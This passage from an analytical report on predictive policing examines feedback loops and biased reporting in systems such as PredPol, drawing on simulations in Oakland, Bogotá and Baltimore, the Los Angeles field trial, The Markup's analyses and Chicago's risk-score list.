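| 10% | 60.5% |
| 50% | 64.6% |
| 90% | 84.1% |
| 100% | 100% |

Ensign and colleagues stress that reported incidents weaken the feedback loop without removing it, but under the urn model the error should be fairly small for a system that forecasts burglary mainly from victims' reports. If two areas have equal crime and residents report it equally often, giving reports any weight eventually brings each area's share to 50%, even if the split starts at 8 to 2.

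These results assume that reports reflect true crime rates. Suppose A and B have equal crime and officers discover it equally often, but residents of A report 51% of crimes and residents of B report 38%. Those are the rates at which rural and urban victims of violence in the United States told the police. The urn would then send 57% of patrols to A (51 / (51 + 38)). Removing the feedback loop would not correct this, because the reporting rates would still differ.

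### The Oakland records in the urn and in PredPol

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with the Oakland data. They compared Top1, the region with the most recorded drug crime, with Top2, the region with the second most, and then with a randomly chosen region. The urn started with one ball for each historical incident: 609 for Top1, 379 for Top2 and 7 for the random region. For true crime rates, they used estimates of daily drug use, which were 3.69 incidents in Top1, 2.82 in Top2 and 2.36 in the random region.

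Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. Each comparison was run 1,000 times, for 1,000 simulated days each time. The last column below applies the formula from the previous example to the Oakland rates.

| | Top1's share at the start | Correct share | Result with discovered incidents only | Predicted share with equal weight on reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
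| Top1 and Top2 | 61.6% | 56.7% | Patrols converged on Top1 | About 60% |
| Top1 and random region | 98.9% | 61.0% | Patrols converged on Top1 | About 66% |

The comparison with Top2 is more informative because Top1's starting share was only five percentage points too high, yet the loop still led to all patrols going there. In the other comparison, the historical records gave Top1 nearly all the patrols from the first day. Including reported incidents brought Top1's share closer to the correct level in both comparisons, but it still settled too high.

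In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced the urn with PredPol's forecasting model. They trained it each day on the previous 180 days of records and used its predicted rates for the two regions to set the probability of patrolling each. Over 300 one-year runs, the predicted shares varied widely between runs and did not converge on the correct values. PredPol also remained vulnerable to feedback when the data included many reported incidents. These results suggest that feedback can make PredPol's forecasts unreliable, but they are weaker evidence that every patrol always ends up in one place.

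### Discarding records to undo the loop

Ensign and colleagues' correction filters the records the model receives without changing the model. The more likely police were to be in an area, the more often the system discards incidents they discovered there. In the urn, this means drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding the new record only if the second ball is the other colour.

An incident in A is therefore kept with probability 1 − x, and an incident in B with probability x. The expected numbers of new balls each day are:

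A-balls = x × (crime rate in A) × (1 − x)

B-balls = (1 − x) × (crime rate in B) × x

Both expressions contain x(1 − x), which cancels when you divide one by the other, so new balls enter in the same ratio as the true crime rates.

Suppose police patrol A on 800 days and B on 200 days, and discover a crime on half the days in each area. They record 400 crimes in A and 100 in B. The system keeps 20% of the records from A and 80% of those from B, which leaves 80 from each. If the urn began with 8 A-balls and 2 B-balls, it would now hold 88 and 82, so A's share would have fallen from 80% to about 52%. (In a real run the patrol probabilities would change as the urn did, so the path would differ slightly.)

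This is a form of Horvitz–Thompson weighting, the survey statistics term for the inverse weighting that the clinic and the lender used. Here, dividing 400 by 0.8 and 100 by 0.2 gives a weighted count of 500 for each area. Weighting uses all 500 records, whereas the discarding rule throws away 340 of them, but discarding also works with software that takes a list of incidents and can't take weights.

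In the Oakland urn runs, the correction appeared to bring patrols to the correct shares, with or without reported incidents. PredPol's forecasts also began to fluctuate around the correct shares but remained noisy.

When the data include reports, the discarding rule needs to apply only to discovered incidents. Reports already enter in the ratio of the true crime rates, and after discarding, so do the discovered incidents. Ensign and colleagues propose an additional step, which gives full weight to reports from the area without a patrol. Algebraically, this step would work by itself, but combining it with the discarding rule overcorrects. In the example with rates of 0.6 and 0.4, A would receive about 58% of patrols instead of 60%.

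### What a police force would need to know

The correction requires knowing, among other things, how police learned of each incident, because discarding reported incidents would introduce a new error. A crime file may not include this information. In the trials by Mohler and colleagues, the software received the date, time, type and address of each crime, which do not show whether an officer discovered it or a victim reported it.

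The other is the probability that police were in each place. An error in this probability distorts the result. Suppose the force thinks it patrols A on 80% of days, but officers go there on 90%. If both places have equal crime, 1,000 days would produce 450 records from A and 50 from B. Keeping 20% of A's records and 80% of B's leaves 90 and 40, so A appears to have 69% of the crime.

Officers in Los Angeles logged when they entered and left the boxes on their maps. These logs would help, but officers visited the boxes only when they had time and chose what to do there. The force would also need to know where they went during the rest of a shift.

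### Places that police never patrol

Every area also needs some chance of a patrol, because neither discarding nor weighting data can reveal crimes in a place where police had no chance to discover any.

Ensign and colleagues satisfied this condition by choosing the destination at random in proportion to predicted crime. PredPol, as Mohler and colleagues describe it, instead selects the 20 boxes with the highest predicted rates. If officers patrolled all of those boxes and nowhere else, every box would have a patrol probability of 1 or 0. The discarding rule would then remove all discovered incidents, leaving a model based only on reports. That might be the best available solution for crimes that victims usually report, but it would leave almost no data on drug crime.

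A force could add randomly chosen boxes to each map, just as the lender made some loans at random, but small boxes make this difficult. The Foothill division of the Los Angeles police covers 119 square kilometres, or about 5,300 boxes. If 2 of the 20 boxes on each day's map were random, officers would make a random visit to each box about once every seven years. Each crime they discovered on such a visit would need a weight of roughly 2,650, so a few chance discoveries could dominate the estimate. Choosing larger areas at random would give more stable results but less detail about where crime occurs.

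### Crimes that are easier to discover in one area

Even if the force knew every patrol probability, the correction would work fully only if officers discovered the same share of crime in every area. They may not, since drug sales, for example, are easier to see on a street than in a private home. If A and B have equal crime but officers discover it on 20% of visits to A and 10% of visits to B, the corrected urn will give A 67% of patrols. That is still better than the uncorrected urn, which would eventually give A all of them.

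The forecast can change how officers behave. Brantingham and colleagues note that officers may be more alert in a box because they know the system has flagged it. They might then record more crime there per hour, and adjusting for patrol time alone would not remove the difference.

Discovery may also rise less than proportionally with patrols, which would weaken the loop. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, assume that each officer in a neighbourhood has a 50% chance of detecting a crime there. The chance that at least one of k officers detects it is:

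P(detected) = 1 − 0.5ᵏ

Suppose two areas have equal crime, and eight officers patrol A while two patrol B. They would detect 99.6% of crimes in A and 75% in B. A would then account for 57% of new records, much closer to its 50% share of crime than to its 80% share of officers. If the force used only the new records to divide its officers, the allocation would soon be almost even. The persistent bias in the urn model therefore depends on discovered crimes continuing to rise in proportion to patrols.

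### More than two areas

Real forecasts cover many places, and crime in them changes over time. Ensign and colleagues expect their correction to extend to more than two areas, but warn that very small patrol probabilities could cause technical difficulties. With more than two areas, keeping an incident with probability 1 − x would no longer work. Instead, if three areas received 60%, 30% and 10% of patrols, a force could keep one-sixth of discovered incidents from the first, one-third from the second and all of them from the third.

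Semsar and colleagues simulated PredPol across neighbourhoods in Baltimore for 300 days, using real crime records from 2019. They varied the number of officers, the types of crime and whether police also received reports or only discovered crimes themselves. In all eight combinations, PredPol's allocation of officers became more unequal between neighbourhoods over time. This makes it less likely that the feedback loop occurs only in models with two areas. Their formula for detecting crime would weaken the feedback if every neighbourhood had several officers, but some versions had only 40 officers, so many neighbourhoods probably had none.

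The trend in Baltimore was less regular than in the urn model. As the pattern of reported crime changed, officers could move towards a new group of neighbourhoods, and inequality could fall for a while before rising again. The urn model cannot show such changes because its crime rates are fixed.

### Patrols that prevent crime

Neither the urn model nor the Baltimore simulation accounts for patrols deterring crime, although deterrence is much of the reason for sending them. Including deterrence could weaken the feedback loop or even reverse it, depending on the crime.

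Suppose an area has 100 drug sales a month, residents report none of them, and police discover 10%. If doubling patrols deters 10 sales and raises the discovery rate to 20%, police will record 18 sales instead of 10. Recorded crime rises although actual crime has fallen, so the model recommends more patrols.

With burglary, extra patrols could have the opposite effect and lower the recorded count. Suppose an area has 100 burglaries a month, victims report half, and police discover none of the rest. If extra patrols prevent 10 burglaries, victims report 45 of the remaining 90. If officers also discover 2 that nobody would have reported, police record 47 burglaries instead of 50. A model trained on these records would lower its forecast and might send the patrols elsewhere, after which burglary could rise again. As with the sepsis warnings, the original forecast would look too high because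 people had acted on it.

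## What trials and simulations of predictive policing found

Vendors of predictive policing reply to the argument about feedback loops by saying that their systems learn from crimes that victims report, and that patrols deter crime instead of merely uncovering more of it. PredPol has said that it leaves out drug offences, traffic citations and arrests. Azavea, which created the rival system HunchLab, has said that its models forecast property and violent crime from victims' reports. Both replies have some support, but victims' reports have their own bias.

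### Whether patrols deter crime

The evidence on deterrence is mixed. A randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, described in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021), found no statistical evidence that patrolling the predicted places reduced crime. In a Pittsburgh trial, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones, with no sign that it had moved to nearby areas. Brantingham and colleagues report that in Los Angeles, at the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% when officers used PredPol's algorithm and by 3.5% when they used maps drawn by police analysts. Only the 7.4% fall was statistically significant, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better than the analysts.

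Officers in Pittsburgh made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols of hot spots. Patrols like these would add very little to arrest records, so a feedback loop based on arrest data would be weak. The Los Angeles trial, described below, had different results for arrests.

### What unequal reporting did in Bogotá

Akpinar and colleagues tested the reply about victims' reports with a simulation based on Bogotá, Colombia. The city's chamber of commerce had surveyed roughly 10,000 people about crime in the first half of 2014. Across 19 districts, 5% to 18% of people had been victims, and 13% to 33% of victims had told the police.

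The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes with a model like PredPol's. They matched the number of crimes in each district to its population and survey results, then marked each crime as reported with a probability equal to the district's reporting rate. They trained one forecasting model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. On each of 189 days, each model picked the 50 cells with the highest predicted crime, each one kilometre square, which together covered about 5.7% of the city. The researchers ran the whole simulation 50 times.

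The model trained on all crimes gave every district about the right number of hot spots. The model trained on reported crimes gave too few to districts where victims seldom called the police and too many to districts where they often did:

| District | Reporting rate | Predicted hot spots compared with the true number | Lowest true crime rate of a predicted hot spot (crimes per cell per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
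| Usaquén | 13% | 20.4% | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 15% | Too few | 0.73 |
| Kennedy | 28% | 126.1% | 0.27 |
| Puente Aranda | 32% | Too many | 0.32 |

A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as a cell in Kennedy to become a hot spot. Differences in reporting rates probably don't explain all of that gap, because victims in Kennedy were only 1.9 times as likely to report a crime.

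Usaquén's reporting rate was a little over half the average for all districts, yet it received only a fifth as many hot spots as it should have. Ranking places by reported crime and selecting only those at the top can magnify differences in reporting. Suppose districts A and B each have four cells, with 100, 90, 80 and 70 crimes, and police can patrol only four of the eight cells. They should patrol the two cells with the most crime in each district. But if victims report 30% of crimes in A and 20% in B, police hear of 30, 27, 24 and 21 crimes in A's cells and 20, 18, 16 and 14 in B's. All four patrols go to A, although victims there are only one and a half times as likely to report a crime as victims in B.

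The simulation had no patrols that could discover or deter crime, so there was no feedback loop and the bias came entirely from reporting. A simple moving average of past crime counts produced similar disparities, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to PredPol's formula.

The bias did not consistently favour rich or poor districts. Reporting rates were below average both in Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and in Ciudad Bolívar (17%), which has large slums. The districts with too many hot spots included middle-class Antonio Nariño and largely working-class Kennedy. The pattern could differ in other cities, depending on who reports crime there.

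### Why correcting for reporting rates only partly worked

Akpinar and colleagues also tried dividing each cell's forecast by its district's reporting rate. This brought the number of predicted hot spots close to correct in most districts, but they were often in the wrong cells within a district.

Correcting for low reporting by dividing every forecast in a district by the same number doesn't change the order of the forecasts. Suppose one cell has 100 crimes and another has 80, and victims report 13% of crimes in both. On average, police would receive 13 reports from the first cell and about 10 from the second, but there is about a 25% chance that the second cell would produce more reports than the first. If victims reported 33% of crimes, that chance would be about 13%. Low reporting therefore makes it harder to tell which cells have the most crime, and the correction doesn't restore the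 missing information.

The correction also magnifies chance fluctuations. In Usaquén it multiplies every forecast by 7.7, so a cell with a few extra reports can jump into the city's top 50. This probably explains why, after the correction, some cells there became hot spots with less crime than they would have needed under the model trained on all crimes.

The researchers simulated only a fortieth of the city's population, so chance affects their results more. But each of their cells covers about 44 times the area of a PredPol box, so the number of crimes per cell may be fairly realistic.

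Correcting each cell separately would require a reporting rate for each one. The survey interviewed an average of about 526 people per district, and interviewing that many in each of the grid's nearly 900 cells would take over 450,000 interviews. Even then, each estimate would be rough. If 18% of the 526 people in a cell were victims and 13% of those victims reported the crime, the margin of error on the reporting rate would be about 7 percentage points. Such surveys also usually record where victims live, which may not be where the crime happened.

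Policing can change how many victims call the police. Akpinar and colleagues cite research in Milwaukee, where residents of Black neighbourhoods became much less likely to report crime after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. The researchers kept reporting rates fixed in their own simulation, so it could not show whether heavy patrols would gradually make an area's reports less complete.

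### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

The Los Angeles trial tested the algorithm on real patrols in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, for 167 to 239 days in each. Every day, the algorithm and a police analyst each produced a map of 20 boxes, and officers received one of the two at random. They did not know how their map had been made. The analysis covers 249 days with the algorithm's map and 261 with an analyst's.

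Brantingham and colleagues used these data to test whether the algorithm led to biased arrests. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, but the researchers counted arrests for every kind of crime. The shares of arrestees who were Black, Latino and White did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). A p-value below 0.05 usually counts as significant.

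The total number of arrests in each division was also similar on both kinds of day, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's choice of places with more crime. To test that explanation, they compared arrests in the boxes with crimes there:

| Division | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst days | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm days | p-value |
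|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 | 0.009 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 | 0.34 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 | 0.75 |

These figures fit the explanation, but they don't rule out an effect of the patrols themselves. If the crime counts include incidents that officers discovered, extra attention to a box could raise both arrests and recorded crimes and leave the ratio unchanged. The boxes also cover a tiny part of each division, so even if arrests there doubled, the division's total might not change noticeably. And if arrests in the boxes doubled while their ethnic mix stayed the same, about twice as many Black and Latino people were arrested there.

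Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders and directors of PredPol and disclosed this interest. Random assignment limits how much it could have affected the results, but they still chose which outcomes to compare. An independent analysis of the same records would strengthen the evidence.

### What the Los Angeles trial could not detect

Comparing algorithm days with analyst days cannot detect a bias that is present on both. Suppose 40% of offenders in a division are Latino, but because of officers' habits, 60% of the people they arrest are Latino, whichever map they carry. The trial would find no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot show whether arrests were biased in general.

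A long-run feedback loop would be just as hard to detect. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random within the same division, so an arrest or crime report from one kind of day could influence the map used on the other, and any loop would have affected both conditions. A loop also had little time to develop. The Foothill trial lasted 172 days, so more than half of the 365 days of records behind its last forecast came from before the trial began.

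The choice of crimes also made a strong feedback loop unlikely, since victims report most car thefts and many burglaries. Brantingham and colleagues warn that forecasts of arrests, or of crimes where officers have more discretion, could give different results.

Arrests also make up only about 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public, or 24,000 of about 1.5 million a year. The researchers had too little data on stops and searches to rule out an increase, though they thought it unlikely that these had risen without affecting arrests. The trial is good evidence against a large, immediate change in the ethnic mix of arrests, but weak evidence about how predictive policing would affect a city over several years.

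### How PredPol compared with hot-spot maps in Baltimore

A simulation can follow the loop for longer and count every crime it generates or replays. Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol in Baltimore with hot-spot mapping, an older method that police often use. Their version, kernel density estimation, places a smooth bump on the map at each recorded crime and adds up the bumps. The highest points are the hot spots. One map used the past month of crimes, and the other used about a year.

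The researchers ran all three methods for 300 days in eight settings, one for each combination of 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and a reporting rate of zero or 40%. They averaged 20 runs of each setting and measured accuracy as the share of crimes that officers detected.

PredPol had the highest average accuracy in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest average gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in police share in five settings, and in police share relative to crime share in six. Inequality between individual neighbourhoods was lowest under PredPol in six settings and under the one-year map in the other two.

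Some of PredPol's advantages were small. When the researchers extended the test to reporting rates of 20% and 60%, PredPol detected on average 27.5% more crime than the one-month map, but only 4.6% more than the one-year map. Its inequality between neighbourhoods was 0.3% lower than the one-year map's. On the last day of the main simulations, the one-year map was the most accurate method in six of the eight settings.

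Another reason accuracy and equality are linked in the simulation is that each officer has a 50% chance of detecting a crime, so each extra officer in a neighbourhood adds fewer detections than the one before. If two neighbourhoods have equal crime and the city has two officers, sending both to one neighbourhood detects 37.5% of all crime, while sending one to each detects 50%. A method that spreads officers more evenly will therefore often score better on accuracy.

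### Whether PredPol's bias grew faster

In their abstract, Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol amplified bias more quickly than hot-spot policing. Their detailed results are less clear, because the fastest method depends on the measure and on the reporting rates included:

| Measure | Settings in which the gap grew (PredPol / one-month map / one-year map) | Fastest change in most of the eight settings | Fastest average change across all reporting rates |
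|---|---|---|---|
| Black–White gap in police share | 4 / 2 / 2 | One-month map | One-month map |
| Black–White gap in police relative to crime | 6 / 4 / 6 | PredPol | PredPol, with no clear lead over the one-year map |
| Inequality of police between neighbourhoods | 8 / 6 / 3 | PredPol | One-month map |
| Inequality of police relative to crime between neighbourhoods | 8 / 6 / 3 | PredPol | PredPol |

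The speeds are also absolute slopes, so a gap closing quickly counts as a fast change, just as one widening quickly does. The number of settings where gaps grew is therefore better evidence of worsening bias. By that measure, PredPol did worst on inequality between neighbourhoods, and the one-year map did best. Using a longer period of past data probably helps because each new day's discoveries have less influence on the map.

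The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the researchers used. Over time, PredPol's patrols mostly shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the data covered only aggravated assaults, but towards White ones when it covered all crimes. With all crimes, the mainly White neighbourhoods of Mount Vernon and Canton were among those that most often received more than their share of police. White neighbourhoods had a larger share of all crime than of aggravated assault, which helps explain the difference.

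Black neighbourhoods received more policing on average in most simulations, so a shift towards White neighbourhoods does not mean that White neighbourhoods had more police overall. If Black neighbourhoods start with more officers, the shift narrows the gap at first and widens it again only if it continues after the two are equal. Semsar and colleagues think that longer simulations might show this reversal, but 300 days were too few to tell.

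The simulation treated Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crimes that took place and gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate. So it could not detect the kind of bias that Akpinar and colleagues found. If past policing had inflated the records for Black neighbourhoods, an allocation that matched those records would look fair in this simulation even though it was not.

### Why a second Baltimore simulation is weaker evidence

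*Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing* (Barman and Barman, 2026) simulated patrols in both Baltimore and Chicago, which could show whether Baltimore is unusual. The simulation used crime records from 2017–2019 for Baltimore and from 2022 for Chicago. It chose patrol locations with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces artificial crime locations and the other tries to distinguish them from real ones. Each month the network learned from that month's recorded crimes and produced locations for 60 officers, who could detect crimes within 700 feet.

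Barman and Barman divided the detection rate for Black residents by the rate for White residents, so a ratio of 1 means equality. In Baltimore the average ratio was 0.95 in 2017, 0.08 in 2018 and 15,714 in 2019. They attribute the 2019 figure to an almost complete withdrawal of patrols from mainly White areas. In Chicago the average ratio was 0.22.

A ratio becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero, even if the two rates are similar. The average difference in detection rates behind the figure of 15,714 was only 1.6 percentage points. Elsewhere, Barman and Barman report ratios of about 0.085 and 0.51 for Baltimore in 2019, apparently with the same number of officers and detection radius. They don't explain the discrepancy. With 30 officers instead of 60, the ratio rose from 0.084 to 7.7. They also used a single random seed, so they could not separate the effect of the data from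 chance differences in how the network trained.

This uncertainty also affects Barman and Barman's test of a remedy, in which they replaced 30% of the training records with artificial ones balanced by race. Detection rose from 3.4% to 4.9% for Black residents and fell from 6.7% to 1.6% for White residents, which changed the ratio from 0.51 to 3.11. They conclude that balancing the data reversed the disparity without removing it. That may be right, since a fixed number of officers cannot increase coverage everywhere, but retraining on the original data might also have changed the ratio substantially.

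Barman and Barman's simulation also had no feedback loop. The network learned from each month's recorded crimes, regardless of what its patrols had detected the month before, and the paper leaves repeated feedback to future work. Its stated design produces 88 monthly results, but it reports 264. Semsar and colleagues' simulation is much better evidence about how patrols change over time, because it fed detected crimes back into the forecasts and averaged repeated runs.

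### Whether the bias comes from the data or the model

Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* that the PredPol model can create a biased loop even with completely random data, so better data alone may not solve the problem. PredPol's formula builds in criminology's near-repeat thesis, that one crime triggers others nearby, which studies support for burglary in particular. Chapman and colleagues contrast this thesis with theories that trace crime to causes such as poverty or mental health, under which crimes need not cluster in this way.

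Semsar and colleagues tested the model on a grid of 1,600 cells. In one version, crimes occurred at random with the same probability in every cell. In another, between 2% and 30% of the initial crimes occurred in 32 chosen cells. A third version imitated English police records. They reported that clearer hot spots formed in all three versions when police patrolled the ten highest-ranked cells.

Semsar and colleagues dispute that this shows a fault in the model. If police can patrol only ten cells, they will concentrate in ten places even when the model gives every cell the same score. Chapman and colleagues also ran a version without feedback, using random crimes, and no hot spots formed, so the model's formula was not enough to create them.

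Random variation in crime records could still start a loop. Suppose each of the 1,600 cells has an average of one crime in the first few days. By chance, about 30 cells would have four or more. A system that ranks cells by recorded crime would send patrols to ten of these, although they are no more dangerous than the rest. If officers then discovered extra crimes there, the same cells would stay at the top. A hot-spot map or a moving average could start the same loop, so the cause is the combination of ranking, limited patrols and new records from the places police visit.

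Akpinar and colleagues' simulation had no patrols, so their results show that biased data can cause harm without a feedback loop. Semsar and colleagues conclude that both the data and the model matter, which seems the better reading of the evidence. The same Baltimore records produced different disparities under different methods, and changing the type of crime reversed the direction of PredPol's bias. A police force could therefore correct its records for unequal reporting and still create a feedback loop, or stop the loop and still neglect places where victims don't call the police.

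### What a decisive field trial would measure

A trial that could settle the question would assign whole areas, instead of days, to different methods. It would need at least three groups:

- **Existing practice.** Analysts or local commanders choose where to patrol.
- **An algorithm trained on all recorded crimes.** Its data include crimes that officers discover during the trial.
- **The same algorithm trained only on victims' reports.** Officers patrol its hot spots in the same way, but their discoveries do not affect its forecasts.

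Comparing the two algorithm groups would isolate the effect of discovered crimes. The trial would need separate records for each group, so that patrols in one could not influence forecasts in another. It should also last well over a year, because forecasts based on the past 365 days of records, like PredPol's, would draw partly on records from before the trial throughout the first year.

The most important measurement would be an estimate of crime that did not come from the police. Researchers could survey residents and visitors before the trial and at regular intervals, asking where each crime happened and whether the victim reported it. Police would need to log where officers went and how they learned of each incident. Researchers should also count stops, searches and arrests by ethnicity and by hour of patrol, because a change in policing might not appear in arrests alone.

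Suppose the survey finds that an area has 50% of the crime in its group throughout the trial. If the algorithm trained on all records raises its forecast for that area from 60% to 80%, while the one trained on victims' reports stays at 60%, discovered crimes are driving a loop. If both forecasts stay at 60%, there is no sign of a loop, but unequal reporting could still be sending the area too many patrols. If the survey instead shows that crime fell where patrols increased, that would support the vendors' claim that patrols deter crime.

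Victim surveys miss drug sales and other crimes without a direct victim, so the trial would answer the question best for burglary, robbery and assault. To be convincing, it would probably need dozens of areas across several cities, far enough apart that patrols in one did not push crime into another. With only three divisions, as in Los Angeles, each group would contain a single division, and researchers could not separate the effect of the method from ordinary differences between the divisions.

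## Where police forces use prediction and what the law forbids

Without such a trial, most evidence about systems in everyday use comes from journalists, inspectors and lawyers. They can often find out what the software recommended, but much less often what officers did in response.

### Where PredPol's predictions fell

In 2021 The Markup, a US technology news organisation, analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 city and county police forces. Gizmodo, another news site, had found the files on an unsecured cloud server. Each prediction gave officers one of PredPol's 500-foot boxes to patrol during a particular shift. The journalists counted the predictions in every census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. They compared the residents of the most and least targeted 5% of block groups with those of the whole jurisdiction.

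| Group | Jurisdictions (of 38) where the group's share was above average in the most-targeted areas | Jurisdictions where its share was above average in the least-targeted areas |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 | 6 |
| Latino residents | 21 | 7 |
| White residents | 8 | 28 |

Low-income households were over-represented in the most-targeted areas of 27 jurisdictions. The pattern was common but often weak. The median correlation between a block group's number of predictions and the White share of its population was −0.26, and for the Black share it was 0.16. Some exceptions had a simple cause, as in Farmers Branch, Texas, where many predictions fell on shopping-centre car parks in affluent White areas and the analysis counted them as targeting the people who lived nearby.

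Block groups are much larger than PredPol's boxes, so the journalists also looked at single blocks in 135 block groups whose populations had changed little since the 2010 census. In 66% of them, the most-targeted block had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the typical block.

PredPol had by then renamed itself Geolitica. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete", partly because the files included test reports generated after some forces had stopped using the software. The Markup had already removed predictions dated outside each force's time as a customer. MacDonald also said that the software has no demographic data, and that some areas got more boxes because their residents reported more crime.

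He may be right about many of those areas, and The Markup had no independent measure of crime to check this against. Its analysis shows who would have received the extra patrols, but not whether those patrols exceeded the area's share of crime. But the Bogotá simulation showed that victims' reports alone can misdirect patrols, and some forces also predicted crimes that victims do not report. PredPol made nearly 9,600 predictions of drug offences in Piscataway, New Jersey. MacDonald said the company advises customers against predicting drug offences but leaves the decision to them.

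In 2018 a team led by one of the company's founders estimated that in Indianapolis the algorithm would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as White residents. The team found a method that reduced the gap but made the predictions somewhat less accurate. MacDonald said the company had not adopted the method because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods".

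It is unclear whether the predictions changed policing. In the 11 jurisdictions that supplied arrest data, the most-targeted areas had more arrests per person than average, but arrest rates there were the same whether or not PredPol had made a prediction that day. Many officers may have ignored the software. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute in most of the predicted locations.

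### How often a prediction matched a crime

Patrols can make a correct forecast look wrong by preventing the crime. Plainfield, New Jersey, avoided this problem because its police bought prediction software but hardly used it. Officers visited only 129 of the 23,760 boxes that the software generated between February and December 2018, and officials said even those visits were coincidences.

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compares the remaining predictions with crimes reported to the police. A prediction counted as correct if a crime of the predicted type occurred during the shift and inside a box 600 feet square, slightly larger than PredPol's, to allow for imprecise addresses. Of 5,722 predictions of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 were correct, or 0.6%. For burglary the rate was 0.1%. The predictions matched 34 of the 336 reported crimes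 of the types forecast, about 10%.

The Markup concluded that this was only slightly better than throwing darts blindly at a map, which seems fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles. If its 139 robberies and assaults had been spread evenly over the city and the day, a randomly placed box would have contained one in about 0.05% of 12-hour shifts. PredPol therefore did roughly 11 times as well as chance for these crimes, and about twice as well as chance for burglary.

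Random placement is a low standard, though, because crime is concentrated in certain places. A list of the previous year's worst blocks might have done equally well. Even at 0.6%, officers would have had to cover about 180 boxes for each one where a robbery or assault was reported. Counting unreported crimes would raise the success rate by an unknown amount.

### Chicago's list of people at risk

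Person-based predictive policing scores people on their risk of committing a crime or being the victim of one. Chicago's police used one of the largest such systems from 2012 to 2019. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions to predict who would shoot someone or be shot in the next 18 months. The first five were known as the Strategic Subject List. Inputs to the later versions included age at latest arrest, past shootings and assaults in which the person was the victim, and arrests for violence or weapons offences.

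In a 2013 pilot of an early version, police commanders received the names of 426 people for preventive action. *Predictions Put Into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared them with similar people who were not on the list. Those on the list were no more or less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers had used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases. If so, being on the list could lead to arrests that would later seem to justify the listing.

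The list had grown to 399,412 people with scores by July 2018, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Everyone arrested in the previous four years received a score, whatever the offence and whether or not a court convicted them. People who had been shot but never arrested received none, because the police had no identification number for victims. The scores were meant to cover everyone at risk of being involved in a shooting, but the data covered only people whom officers had arrested.

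The scores also went out of date because the police did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019. They stayed the same for people who had since been arrested and people who had stayed out of trouble, but at least new arrests could not raise anyone's score.

Officers often misunderstood what a score meant. About 16% of the people with scores were confirmed gang members, but one district commander put the figure at about 95%, and an intelligence officer believed all of them were. The police used the scores to offer people social services and to help choose targets for tougher prosecution. They also included scores in arrest reports, which other agencies could read. People whom police had visited because of a score could face harsher charges if arrested again.

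### Records from unlawful policing

Chicago's scores relied on arrests by a force that federal investigators had found to be violating the constitution. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) looked for similar cases and identified 13 US jurisdictions that had developed or used predictive policing around the time when official investigations or court-monitored agreements were addressing corrupt, biased or illegal policing. In nine, the predictive system had access to records from the period of misconduct. For the other four, there was too little public information to tell.

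This shows that the systems could have learned from such records, but not how much any forecast changed. The evidence is strongest for Chicago, where the inputs were public, though one claim about it needs correcting. Richardson and colleagues cite an analysis in which more than a third of the people on the published list had never been arrested or been the victim of a crime. The inspector general, who had access to internal police data, reported that everyone with a score had been arrested. The published file may have included only certain kinds of arrest.

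From 2012, New Orleans used software from the data company Palantir to look for people likely to be involved in violence. The data included police reports and the cards that officers filled in after stopping people. The US Department of Justice had found a pattern of unlawful stops and arrests in the city, and racial disparities in youth arrests too large to attribute entirely to differences in offending. According to city documents, the people the system identified were overwhelmingly young, Black and male. Richardson and colleagues think the biased records partly explain this, but accept that there could be other reasons.

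Police misconduct can also keep crimes out of the data. Investigators in Maricopa County, Arizona, found that discriminatory policing of Latino residents had made victims and witnesses less willing to report crime. In New York, some commanders under pressure to show that serious crime was falling went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints. Both problems would remain even if a vendor excluded every arrest from its data.

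### Why police stopped using these systems

Police and city officials rarely gave measured bias as their reason for ending a system:

| System | Ended | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir in New Orleans | 2018 | The city cancelled the contract after a backlash over its secrecy |
| Risk scores in Chicago | November 2019 | Federal grant money was running out |
| PredPol in West Springfield, Massachusetts | 2019 | Police did not want to pay to learn what they already knew |
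| PredPol in Los Angeles | April 2020 | The police chief cited financial pressure from the pandemic |
| PredPol in Piscataway, New Jersey | By 2021 | The police chief considered it "useless" |

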